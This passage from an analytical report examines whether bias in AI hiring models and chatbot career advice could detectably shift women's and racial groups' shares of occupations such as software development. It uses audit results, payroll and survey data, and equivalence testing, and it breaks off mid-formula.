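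AI scoring favored women once the interviews were complete. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 applicants, 41% of whom were women. Women made up 37% of the recruiters' top quarter and 52% of the tool's. The gap looks larger for the top tenth, but so many applicants tied on the recruiters' scores that their top tenth and top quarter were the same people. The tool read only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened, which may explain part of the difference. Avery and colleagues compiled these shortlists from the scores, so the result is about evaluations, not hires. When they checked LinkedIn a year later, the AI scores predicted who had a new job better than the recruiters' scores did.

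A live conversation with an AI interviewer also puts some applicants off. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior software job to either the usual screening or a process that began with an AI interview. Three-quarters of those invited to the interview never completed it, and the dropout rate was 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. Because so few people finished, that gap made women about 6% less likely than men to remain, which would reduce the female share of a pool from 20% to 19.1%.

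Recruiters then shortlisted 35 people from each group. Those shortlisted after an AI interview passed the final human interview at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the other group, although the estimate is imprecise. A comparison of two lists of 35 could reliably detect only a change in women's share of about 27 percentage points or more. Aka and colleagues followed some of the applicants on LinkedIn for five months, which showed who reported a new job but not whether AI interviews had changed the makeup of the occupation.

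In the largest experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel studied about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines, some interviewed by people and others by an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. The AI interviews raised the proportion of applicants who received an offer from 8.7% to 9.7%, and the proportion who were still in the job after a month from 4.6% to 5.4%.

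These are actual hires, but the same percentage increase for women and men leaves women's share unchanged. About 60% of the applicants were women. If women's share of offers was also 60%, and AI interviews raised women's offers by 15% and men's by 7.5%, women's share would rise by only 1.6 points. Even this experiment could not reliably detect such a change, because with 1,179 offers after human interviews and 3,904 after AI interviews, the minimum detectable change is about 4.6 points.

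Jabarian also told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that applicants interviewed by AI reported half as much gender discrimination. That result comes from a survey that only about one in seven of the invited applicants completed, and it doesn't show whether more women were hired.

### From a model's bias to the workforce share

Suppose that 20% of applicants for developer jobs are women, and that a model accepts 43% of the women and 40% of the men, a gap close to the average in the audit by Arcuschin and colleagues. Women's share of those accepted is then

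$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.43}{0.20 \times 0.43 + 0.80 \times 0.40} = 21.2\%$$

If everyone accepted is equally likely to be hired, women's share of hires rises by 1.2 percentage points. If half of all hiring uses the model and women remain 20% of hires in the other half, their share of all hires rises by 0.6 points. With 5% of the workforce replaced each year, about 22% of a change in their share of hires shows up in their share of the workforce within five years, so women's share of developers rises by 0.13 points.

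In an occupation of 2,254,000 people, that is about 2,900 women. The ACS would show a statistically significant difference about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing had changed. After ten years the rise would be 0.23 percentage points, still far too small to detect.

The size of the effect depends more on the ratio of the two acceptance rates than on the gap between them. A model that accepts 43% of women and 40% of men favors women by 7.5%. When a job attracts so many applicants that the model accepts only 8% of women and 5% of men, the same three-point gap favors women by 60%. The table shows how this and other assumptions change the result.

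| Women and men accepted | Hiring that uses the model | Women's share of the model's choices | Rise in intake share | Rise in workforce share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% and 40% | Half | 21.2% | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 43% and 40% | All | 21.2% | 1.2 | 0.26 |
| 52% and 40% | Half | 24.5% | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| 8% and 5% | Half | 28.6% | 4.3 | 0.95 |
| 78% and 40% | Half | 32.8% | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| 8% and 5% | All | 28.6% | 8.6 | 1.9 |

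*The last two columns are in percentage points.*

Only the last two rows reach 1.4 points, the smallest change that the ACS can reliably detect among developers. If half of hiring used the model, the model would have to accept women at nearly twice the rate of men to cause a change that large. To reach the CPS's limit of 3.5 points within five years, it would have to accept women at more than four times the rate of men.

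Audits measure gaps in percentage points, but they don't show whether a gap would stay the same for an employer that accepts a much smaller share of applicants. A three-point gap measured when many applicants are accepted might shrink to a fraction of a point when few are. The 8% and 5% rows are therefore possible but speculative.

Faster turnover makes less difference than a larger bias. At the 11.1% rate that the Bureau of Labor Statistics once projected for the average occupation, the first row's result would be 0.25 points instead of 0.13. The effect also depends on an occupation's starting makeup. If half of the applicants were women, the 43% and 40% rates would raise women's share of hires by 1.8 points instead of 1.2.

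The AI scoring in the experiment by Avery and colleagues suggests a much larger effect than the one in the first row. The tool's top quarter had 1.8 times as many women per man as the recruiters' top quarter. If women would otherwise be 20% of hires, the same proportional increase in the ratio of women to men would raise their share to about 31%. If this happened in half of hiring, women's share of the workforce would rise by about 1.3 points in five years, just short of what the ACS can reliably detect. The change would be detectable sooner among developers aged 20 to 24 if the tool affected their hiring equally. This estimate is probably near the upper end of the plausible range, because it assumes that every difference on a shortlist carries through to hiring.

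All these calculations assume that the method the model replaces treats women and men equally. If recruiters already accepted 43% of women and 40% of men, adopting a model with the same bias would change nothing.

### Why the effect could be larger

If many employers use the same model, its bias affects more hiring and is less likely to be offset by the biases of other models. Ten equally popular models with independent biases of about three points, some favoring women and some favoring men, would typically have a combined bias of about one point, while a single model used everywhere would have a bias of about three. The interview platform in the experiment by Avery and colleagues had more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies, as customers and had hosted over 70 million interviews.

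Using separate models may not help much if they share a bias. Arcuschin and colleagues found gender biases in hiring in five models from four companies (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba), and all five models favored women.

A shared model also makes it harder for a rejected applicant to succeed elsewhere. Suppose that women are 20% of applicants and that everyone applies to five employers, each of which accepts 43% of women and 40% of men. If the employers decide independently, 94.0% of women and 92.2% of men receive at least one acceptance. Women are then 20.3% of the people accepted somewhere, so repeated applications remove most of the bias. If all five employers use one model that produces the same result for an applicant each time, the rates remain 43% and 40%, women's share is 21.2%, and repeated applications remove none of the bias.

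Influence that begins in childhood could add up over several decisions. If AI made girls and women 3% less likely to continue at each of four stages, such as choosing a school subject, choosing a degree, first applying for a job and accepting an offer, their share of new developers would fall from 20% to about 18.1%. The experiments described here tested university students and job applicants, so they give no estimate for children. Any effect on children would take many years to reach the workforce.

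### Why it could be smaller

Recruiters can offset the skew in a model's recommendations. At Jobindex, the ratio was 0.70 among the model's top candidates, 0.79 among those recruiters contacted from its list, and 0.88 among those they later found themselves. But human review doesn't always help. Kaya and Bogers cite research in which biased recommendations from language models changed people's decisions.

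Different parts of one hiring process can also offset each other. If an AI interview causes women to drop out at the rate Aka and colleagues found, and a model then accepts 43% of the remaining women and 40% of the men, women's share of those accepted is 20.2%, almost the same as at the start. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment service that found equality overall but disparities by salary, age and combinations of characteristics.

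Family, teachers, pay and working conditions also influence which careers people choose. A student who receives a stereotyped suggestion may never act on it, and one who does might have made the same choice anyway.

Developers may also correct a bias before it has much effect on the workforce. If the model in the first row of the table stopped favoring women after two years, women's share of the workforce would peak less than 0.06 points above its previous path and then slowly return to it. But companies don't always update the models they use. Jobindex never retrained its recommendation model during the 27 months that Kaya and Bogers studied.

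## What payroll and survey studies have found since 2022

Recruiters and applicants can offset a bias that appears in an experiment, so only employment data can show its real effect. Most research since 2022 uses such data to count jobs in occupations with high and low AI exposure. Some of these studies count women and men separately, but none of them directly measures a change in who works in an occupation.

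### Payroll records of young workers

ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, serves firms that employ over 26 million people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) follows 3.5 to 5 million of those workers each month, and its August 2026 update covers data through June 2026. The researchers include only full-time staff at firms with records for every month since January 2021, so that a firm joining or leaving ADP doesn't look like hiring or layoffs. They divide occupations into five groups by AI exposure, based on GPT-4's ratings of each task.

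Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If it had also grown by 10% in the exposed occupations, it would now be 1.10 times its original level instead of 0.89 times. The shortfall is

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

up from 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4%. ADP's chief economist, Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was still shrinking in July, by 1.3%.

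The shortfall comes from reduced hiring, since young workers did not become more likely to leave exposed occupations. Biased advice or screening would also affect hiring, but employers could hire fewer people without changing the proportion who are women.

### Differences between young women and young men

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll results every month, added a breakdown by gender in July 2026:

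| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share working in the most exposed group | 43.8% | 32.4% |
| Share working in the second most exposed group | 21.2% | 18.1% |
| Employment growth a year since November 2022, most exposed group | −4.5% | −2.5% |
| Employment growth a year since November 2022, least exposed group | +1.3% | +2.7% |
| Employment growth in the latest year, most exposed group | −5.4% | −3.1% |
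| Employment growth in the latest year, least exposed group | −3.6% | +1.1% |

The lab concludes that AI-related gender differences arise mainly because women and men work in different mixes of occupations. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, goes further and attributes most of the whole gap to this difference.

The published rates don't support the broader version, because most of the gap between women's and men's employment growth arises among women and men whose occupations have similar AI exposure. Young women are 14.5 percentage points more likely than young men to work in the two most exposed of the five occupation groups. Employment of young workers grew about six points a year more slowly in those two groups than in the other three, so the difference in mix alone would hold women's overall growth about 0.9 points a year below men's. But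 women's employment also grew more slowly than men's within groups, by 2.0 points a year in the most exposed group and 1.4 points in the least exposed.

If women were half of the young workers in both groups in November 2022, these growth rates imply that their share had fallen by about 1.9 percentage points in the most exposed group and 1.2 points in the least exposed by June 2026. The difference, about 0.6 points before rounding, is a rough measure of how much of the fall could be related to AI exposure. Even that is doubtful, because in the latest year the gap between women's and men's growth was twice as large in the least exposed group (4.7 points) as in the most exposed (2.3 points). The dashboard gives no standard errors for these rates.

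Women's share of an exposure group can also fall without falling in any occupation. Each group contains about 150 occupations, and women and men hold different jobs within it. In the most exposed group, customer service is the largest occupation for women, while men are more concentrated in technical work such as software development. Suppose a group contained only 100,000 customer service workers, 65% of them women, and 100,000 developers, 20% of them women. If customer service jobs fell by 19% and developer jobs by 4%, women's employment would fall by about 15% and men's by about 9%, the same declines as among young women and men in ADP's most exposed group over the whole period. Women's share of the group would drop by 1.9 percentage points, with no change in either occupation's makeup.

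(The real jobs did not follow this pattern exactly, since the dashboard also shows a large decline among young developers.)

The payroll records could provide a more direct test because they include both occupation and gender. The 4.6 million workers whom the lab matched to an occupation in November 2022 are about 3% of everyone employed in the United States. If the records covered 3% of developers aged 20 to 24, or about 3,900 people, the minimum detectable change in women's share would be about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 5.8 in the ACS and 14.7 in the CPS. The 2.6-point estimate treats the workers in the records as a random sample of young developers, although they are not a random sample.

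### Why payroll and survey results differ

In the ADP data, employment of young workers grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth from 2022 to 2024. In the ACS, it grew only 2.2 points less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for the ACS figure that runs from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more, so sampling error in the ACS is too small to explain the difference between the two datasets.

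The two sources agree closely on some industries but not on others. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23.1 points in ADP and 21.3 in the ACS. In education, health and public administration, young workers in exposed occupations did 7.4 points worse than others in ADP but 24.5 points better in the ACS. Those industries make up 24% of young workers' employment in the ACS but 16% in ADP, which also has too many large firms and very few with under ten employees. Requiring every firm to have existed throughout the period distorts the ADP sample further. Total employment at these firms grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% on all US nonfarm payrolls. When the researchers let firms enter and leave the sample, employment fell by 3.7%.

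The ACS figure is also hard to interpret because the Census Bureau substantially revised the population totals behind the 2024 survey, mainly to reflect better estimates of migration. The Bureau advises users to compare percentages across years instead of numbers of people. Counting respondents without weights increases the ACS gap from 2.2 points to 4.7. The revision matters less for women's share of an occupation, which is a percentage.

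Selection also affects the gender results. The table shows the percentage of workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups in 2022, according to each source.

| | Women | Men | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 65.8% | 50.8% | 15.0 |
| CPS | 37.8% | 31.4% | 6.4 |
| ACS | 41.4% | 34.0% | 7.4 |

Nationally, the difference in occupational mix is about half as large as in the payroll records. If growth rates were the same, it would keep young women's growth about 0.4 points a year below men's, instead of 0.9.

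The selection bias could also change over time. A developer who leaves an ADP client for a start-up that doesn't use ADP disappears from the sample, as if she had stopped being a developer. If women began to make this move more often than men, the share of women in the records would fall even if the national share stayed the same.

Missing job titles could have a similar effect. ADP has no title for about 30% of workers, and the researchers fill many of the gaps with an earlier or later title from the same person's record. They find the same pattern either way, but among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed fifth falls by 12% with the filled-in titles and by 8% without them. Missing titles could distort a gender share if they became more common for one gender than the other. Suppose women are 20% of an occupation and 30% of both women and men are missing titles. If the missing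 fraction rose to 35% for women only, women's measured share would fall by 1.2 points.

### Survey studies of jobs and hiring

Chandar had found little effect of AI on total employment in an earlier paper using the CPS. He told the journalist Thompson, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, that the main advantage of the ADP data was precision. The CPS reaches only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a month, so researchers using it have to combine many occupations, use wider age groups, or both.

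A November 2026 update to *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025) compared 451 occupations between the first halves of 2023 and 2026. It used language models to rate each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of the job AI could do, at four dates from before ChatGPT to the arrival of AI agents. Where exposure had risen by one standard deviation more, about the gap between the average office job and the average computing job, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% more. Total employment showed no significant difference.

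This result, from a representative survey, supports the payroll result, but the decline appears in different jobs. Office and administrative occupations account for 42% of the estimated decline. Customer service, one of these occupations, accounts for about a quarter of the total. Computing occupations account for only 2%, although their exposure rose most. The decline was clear only among young workers without a degree. For young graduates, the estimated decline was 2.9%, with a standard error of 3.5.

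The estimated decline among workers under 30 was 3.2% for the three years ending in the last quarter of 2025 and 8.2% for the three years ending one quarter later. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.7 points, and the first is based on two months of data because of the government shutdown. A jump that large in three months is more likely to include some sampling error than to reflect a sudden collapse in hiring. Dominski and colleagues also found almost no decline (0.7%) in the years before ChatGPT, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 4% decline.

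The most useful result for measuring an occupation's makeup is that the share of full-time workers who were under 30 fell by 1.6 points for each standard deviation of exposure. The standard error was 0.36, so the smallest detectable change is about one point per standard deviation. Sampling error should be roughly similar for women's share, so a similar regression could probably detect a difference of about one point per standard deviation in how that share had changed. The most and least exposed quarters of occupations are 2.6 standard deviations apart, so the change in women's share would have to differ by about 2.6 points between them to be detected. A bias like the average one in audits of hiring models would change women's share by about 0.13 points in five years, which is far below that threshold.

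A shift toward older workers can by itself change women's share of an occupation, but only slightly. If women were 25% of workers under 30 and 19% of older workers, a 1.6-point fall in the under-30 share of the occupation's workers would lower women's share by 0.1 points.

Other CPS studies measure unemployment. According to a 2026 review by Brookings, a Washington research institute, Eckhardt and Goldschlag found in 2025 that unemployment had risen less in occupations with more AI exposure, and most of their conclusions held across several exposure scores. In a March 2026 report from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose tasks hardly appear in Claude's usage data. They found no significant difference in how unemployment had changed since ChatGPT's release, and estimated that their method could detect a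 difference of about one percentage point.

An exposed group's gender or racial makeup could change by almost any amount while its unemployment rate rises by only one point. If the group has 100 workers, half of them women, and unemployment rises from 3% to 4%, women's share of those still employed falls only from 50% to 49.5%, even if every newly unemployed person is a woman. A change in hiring may not raise the group's unemployment rate at all, because the CPS assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who never gets a first job as a developer therefore doesn't count as an unemployed developer.

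Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. Starts in the most exposed occupations were 14% lower on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a difference that was barely statistically significant. This implies a standard error of about seven points. Estimating the fall separately for women and men and comparing them would roughly double the standard error, to 14 points. The women's rate would have to fall by about 40% relative to the men's before the survey could reliably detect the difference. If women had been half of those starting new jobs, a fall that large would reduce their share to 37.5%.

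The unemployment studies and the payroll study disagree less than they appear to, because employers can hire fewer young people without laying anyone off. Dominski and colleagues found no rise in unemployment among workers under 30 in exposed occupations, even though the number of these workers fell. They also linked monthly interviews to measure entry into these occupations directly. The estimated fall in entry was about the same size as its standard error, except among young workers without a degree.

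The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the occupational mix, meaning each occupation's share of all jobs. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, its researchers report that the mix changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than after the arrival of computers and the internet, and that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. They say their method would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one. It also can't detect changes in an occupation's gender or racial makeup, because the mix would stay the same if men in nursing traded jobs with an equal number of women in construction.

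Full population records avoid the sampling problem. Dominski and colleagues cite several studies that found little overall effect of AI on employment or earnings, including Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), which used Danish administrative records. They also cite three 2026 studies of Nordic administrative data that show little effect on young workers. Such records can measure the makeup of an occupation almost exactly, but small countries have few people in each occupation. If an occupation has 5,000 workers and takes in 250 a year, 20% of them women on average, chance alone will typically move women's share of the newcomers by 2.5 percentage points. Finding a lasting change in hiring would still take data from several years or many occupations.

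### Race and the use of AI within occupations

Much less is known about race. The payroll dashboard has no racial breakdown, and most of the survey evidence describes who worked in exposed occupations to begin with. Massenkoff and McCrory found that, just before ChatGPT's release, the most exposed workers were 11 percentage points more likely to be white than unexposed workers, almost twice as likely to be Asian, and 16 points more likely to be women.

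These differences would produce between-occupation changes if exposed jobs declined. If the two groups were the same size and employment in the exposed group fell by 10%, the white share of both groups combined would fall by about 0.3 points and women's share by about 0.4 points. The fall in the white share is the opposite of what many people would expect from biased AI systems. Because both shares would fall even if no occupation's makeup changed, this comparison can't test whether AI affects hiring within an occupation.

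There is direct evidence that men and women in the same occupations differ in their use of AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares European women and men in the same broad occupations. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely than women to adopt generative AI. In the middle three-fifths, the gap did not vary significantly with exposure. A difference in use could eventually affect who keeps a job, but the effect would probably be small. If using AI made people 10% more likely to stay employed, the 7.5-point gap would make men about 0.75% more likely than women to stay employed. In an occupation that is half female, women's share would then fall by about 0.2 percentage points.

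The gap may also be temporary. *From Exposure to Adoption* cites research that found much smaller gender differences in AI use by late 2025. Some of the gap could also come from women and men doing different jobs within the same broad occupation code.

### Other explanations for the decline

Interest rates began to rise eight months before ChatGPT's release, and the pandemic had already changed where people worked and whom employers wanted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how much employment of workers aged 22 to 25 changed from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth.

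| Factors held constant | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

*Percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.*

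The Brookings review describes research in which job postings for AI-exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. That timing fits the rise in interest rates better than it fits ChatGPT. Controlling for interest-rate sensitivity barely changes the payroll estimate. But the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs. Better evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept growing long after rates peaked.

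**Remote work.** If working from home makes it harder to train beginners, employers might hire fewer of them in the same office jobs that are exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI in data from online professional profiles and job postings. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on ADP data, the relationship with AI exposure became stronger and the one with remote work mostly disappeared. In the CPS, Dominski and colleagues found that adjusting for each occupation's rate of remote work reduced the estimated decline among young workers by up to half, so remote work could explain part of the decline.

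**Education.** Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates cuts the payroll estimate by half or more. Something other than AI may have affected graduate jobs, such as weaker skills among students whose education the pandemic disrupted. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case holding education constant removes part of AI's effect. The data can't easily separate these explanations, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. With all three factors held constant, the 95% confidence interval in the longer sample runs from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 3, which includes both the original estimate and zero.

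Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, which had ended by November 2022. The remaining 17 came afterward, so a return to normal does not explain them. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that with the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and it attributes the earlier part mainly to factors other than AI. An analyst who treats every change in women's share since 2022 as a possible effect of AI would therefore include at least a year in which other causes probably dominated.

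Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use Claude to carry out whole tasks, by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in such use. It did not fall similarly where people mainly use Claude to help with their own work. Higher interest rates or more remote work wouldn't obviously produce that difference, so it favors AI over the other explanations.

All of these tests concern the number of young workers in an occupation, which can fall without changing women's share. Changes in diversity and immigration policy are more serious alternative explanations for shifts in gender and racial makeup, because they can directly affect each group's share of newcomers. Brookings says recent employment patterns could reflect other differences between occupations, including reliance on immigrant workers and exposure to tariffs. None of the controls in the table measures immigration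 or diversity policy.

Immigration policy could change an occupation's racial makeup more than the biases found in audits. Suppose that immigrants from one racial group made up 30% of the newcomers to an occupation and that new visa limits reduced this to 20%. If 5% of the workforce were replaced each year, the group's share of the occupation would fall by about 1.4 points in three years. The average bias found in audits would produce about a tenth of that change in five years.

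Diversity programs pose a different problem because some employers may have cut them while adopting AI screening. If women's share of new hires then fell, comparing exposed occupations with unexposed ones would separate the two causes only if the programs had been equally common in both. Comparing firms would work better, since some ended their programs without adopting AI screening and others adopted it but kept their programs. Researchers can't currently make that comparison with the ADP research data, because ADP removes the firms' names and they can't match the firms to outside records.

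## What a finding of no change would rule out

Suppose an analyst compares women's share of software developers in 2022 and 2030 and finds no statistically significant difference. The data would be compatible with no change, but they could also be compatible with a change large enough to matter, so the finding alone would not show that AI had no effect.

### What the confidence interval excludes

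A 95% confidence interval contains every value that a two-sided test at the 5% level would not reject. Tan (2026), in *Two Kinds of Nothing*, calls a null result "bounded" if the interval excludes every effect large enough to matter, and "vacuous" if it does not. If the estimated change were zero, the interval would be about plus or minus 1 percentage point for developers in the American Community Survey (ACS) and about plus or minus 20 for statisticians in the Current Population Survey (CPS). Neither result would be significant, but the first would rule out changes larger than about 1 point, while the second would rule out only those larger than about 20.

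A null result can also rule out important changes in only one direction. If the ACS showed a fall of 0.5 points among developers, the interval would run from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 0.5. For someone who cares about changes of one point or more, that would rule out an important rise but not an important fall.

Economists often claim to find no effect when their estimates can't rule out a sizable one. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, re-examined 135 claims of no effect from leading economics journals. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates behind them could not rule out effects larger than a generous threshold, mainly because the estimates were too imprecise.

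*Equivalence testing* addresses this problem by requiring evidence that any change is small. The analyst chooses the smallest change that would matter, assumes the true change is at least that large, and tries to reject that assumption using the data. This takes two one-sided tests, one for a large fall and one for a large rise. With each test at the 5% level, both reject the assumption when the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the threshold in either direction. The table applies a threshold of two points to four possible results for developers.

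| Survey and observed change | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.5 | No | Any change is smaller than two points |
| ACS, −1.1 | −1.9 to −0.3 | Yes | A real fall of less than two points |
| ACS, −1.5 | −2.3 to −0.7 | Yes | A real fall that may exceed two points |
| CPS, −0.3 | −2.4 to +1.8 | No | Inconclusive |

*Changes and intervals are in percentage points.*

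### Who should choose the threshold

The choice of threshold can decide the result. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) points out that a very narrow threshold leaves the test with little power, and a very wide one makes a finding of equivalence meaningless. If nothing had changed among developers, ACS data would show that the change was smaller than one point only about 29% of the time. Raising the threshold to about 1.45 points would increase that to 80%, so an analyst who wants a clear answer has a reason to choose the wider threshold.

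Fitzgerald recommends that researchers ask independent experts or people affected by the issue for the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, and use the median answer. Registering a threshold in advance isn't enough, because a researcher who wants to find no effect can register a large one. A company that sells hiring software would have a reason to do this, while a campaign group would have a reason to choose a small one. But a median can hide disagreement about values, so the analyst should also publish the interval around the estimate so that readers can apply their own threshold.

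Lakens, in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, describes several grounds for choosing a threshold, including theory and a comparison of costs and benefits. If half of hiring used a model with the average bias found in audits, women's share of developers would change by about 0.2 percentage points by 2030, so a threshold based on that prediction would be too narrow for either survey to test. To illustrate costs and benefits, Lakens cites an analysis in which training older drivers was worth the money if it cut their risk of a collision by 25%. Testing a hiring model presumably costs much less than banning it, so a smaller change in the workforce would justify testing.

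A third approach, suited to checking an earlier finding, sets the threshold at the effect that the original study had a one in three chance of detecting. If a study using two years of CPS data had reported a significant fall among developers, the threshold would be about 1.9 points. The ACS could test that claim well, because if nothing had changed, its data would rule out a fall that large almost every time.

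Tan adds that the threshold needs units that a decision-maker would use. Here it must also specify whether it refers to women's share of newcomers or of everyone in the occupation. If 5% of the workforce is replaced each year, a three-point shift in women's share of newcomers moves their share of the workforce by only one point in eight years. People who agree that "one point matters" may therefore disagree about the result if they have different shares in mind.

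If nobody set a threshold in advance, a study can still report which effects its data exclude, without calling the remaining ones negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes this approach.

### A null result for developers in 2030

If the survey estimates zero change in women's share of the occupation between 2022 and 2030, the turnover formula converts the interval around that estimate into limits on women's share of intake. This assumes that women's share would have stayed constant without AI and that the occupation codes remain comparable.

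| | CPS | ACS |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the change in workforce share | ±2.5 | ±1.0 |
| Constant shifts in intake share excluded, if AI acted on hiring from 2022 | Beyond about 7.5 | Beyond about 3 |
| Constant shifts excluded, if AI's influence reached the workforce only after four years | Beyond about 14 | Beyond about 5.5 |

*All figures are in percentage points.*

These limits are wide. If women would otherwise have been 20.3% of newcomers, a three-point fall means nearly one in five women who would have become developers did not. A finding of no change in the ACS would only just rule out a loss that large. With the four-year delay, the ACS limit corresponds to losing about a third of the women, and the CPS limit to losing about three-quarters.

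If AI began affecting hiring in 2022, a finding of no change in the ACS would rule out a shift of more than about 1.6 percentage points in the Black share of people entering software development. That is about 30% of Black workers' current share of developers, which is 5.4%.

Finding no change in the ACS would still contradict some predictions. If half of all hiring since 2022 had favored women as strongly as the AI scoring tool that Avery and colleagues tested did, women's share of developers would have risen by about 1.8 percentage points, well outside the interval. If that pattern began only in 2026, the rise would be about one point, at the edge of the interval. With either start date, the average bias found in audits would produce a change far inside the interval, so finding no change would not be evidence against the audits.

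The minimum detectable change is the smallest change the comparison was likely to detect, while the excluded range depends on the actual result. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) report both in *Bias at the Borderline*, a study of peer review at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They also warn that their null result is "not an exoneration", because their test could miss some kinds of discrimination.

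### What could still be happening

A comparison that ends in 2030 could not rule out a slow effect from career advice that chatbots gave to 14-year-olds in 2023, because few of them would be developers by then. Even an influence on university students could be missed. If it lowered women's share of new developers by five points from 2026, their share of the workforce would be only 0.9 points lower in 2030, which is within the ACS interval, but 2.5 points lower in 2040. Degree records could show the effect earlier, as a fall in women's share of computing graduates in the late 2020s.

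A feedback loop could be even slower. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* makes a similar point about repeated AI revisions of a text. Small effects can add up over many rounds to more than the limit on the effect at one stage.

A finding of no change would not rule out opposite effects that cancel. For example, if career advice deterred 7% of the women who would have applied, screening models that accept 43% of women and 40% of men would almost exactly offset the loss.

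Effects at different employers can also cancel out. If one hiring model adds four points to women's share of hires and another subtracts four, and each is used for the same number of hires, women's overall share will not change. The first model's effect does not help the women whom the second model rejects. To find such effects, an analyst would need women's share of applicants, interviews and hires at each employer, and a record of which model each employer used.

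Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar pattern among borderline papers with equal reviewer scores. Overall, papers from outside Western, rich, democratic countries had an acceptance rate 0.4 percentage points higher than the others, but it was 2.6 points lower when an earlier public version made the authors identifiable and 1.8 points higher when it did not.

A finding of no change in women's share of an occupation would not rule out changes within it. Suppose that half of all developers are junior and half senior, and that women make up 20% of both groups. If women became 24% of juniors and 16% of seniors, their overall share would stay at 20%, but fewer of them would hold the better-paid senior jobs. The same could happen between specialties such as web interfaces and machine learning. The surveys' code for software developers does not separate these groups, but employers' records of job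 titles, levels and pay could show the change. Dominski and colleagues found no detectable change in total employment in AI-exposed occupations but did find changes in the mix of positions and in average pay, which is some evidence that totals can hide such shifts.

A finding of no change would not rule out that AI preserved an existing imbalance. If women's share of developers would have risen by 0.2 percentage points a year without AI, a constant share means that AI, or something else, held it 1.6 points below its expected level in 2030. This could happen if women's share of applicants rose while a model trained on past hiring kept their share of hires the same. The clearest sign would be a rise in women's share of qualified applicants without a similar rise in their share of hires, mainly at employers that use such models. Comparing developers with occupations that had the same earlier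 trend but little exposure to AI would also help, if the trends would have stayed alike without AI.

A finding of no change rules out less when the analyst allows for an earlier trend. If the standard error on that trend is 0.1 points a year, it grows to 0.8 points over eight years. The ACS interval then widens from about 1.0 point on each side to 1.8, and the finding rules out only shifts in the intake share of about 5.5 points or more, instead of three or more.

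### When a significant result is misleading

The opposite mistake is to trust a significant result from a survey that had little chance of detecting the true effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, show that such a result is likely to overstate the size of the effect (a Type M, or magnitude, error) and may have the wrong sign (a Type S error).

Suppose women's share of computer programmers really falls by one point over five years. The standard error of the difference in the CPS is about 2.96 points, so an observed change will be significant only if it is at least 5.8 points, nearly six times the true change.

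Some of those results will show a rise. If $D$ is the size of the true change, $s$ is the standard error and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, the fraction of significant results with the wrong sign is

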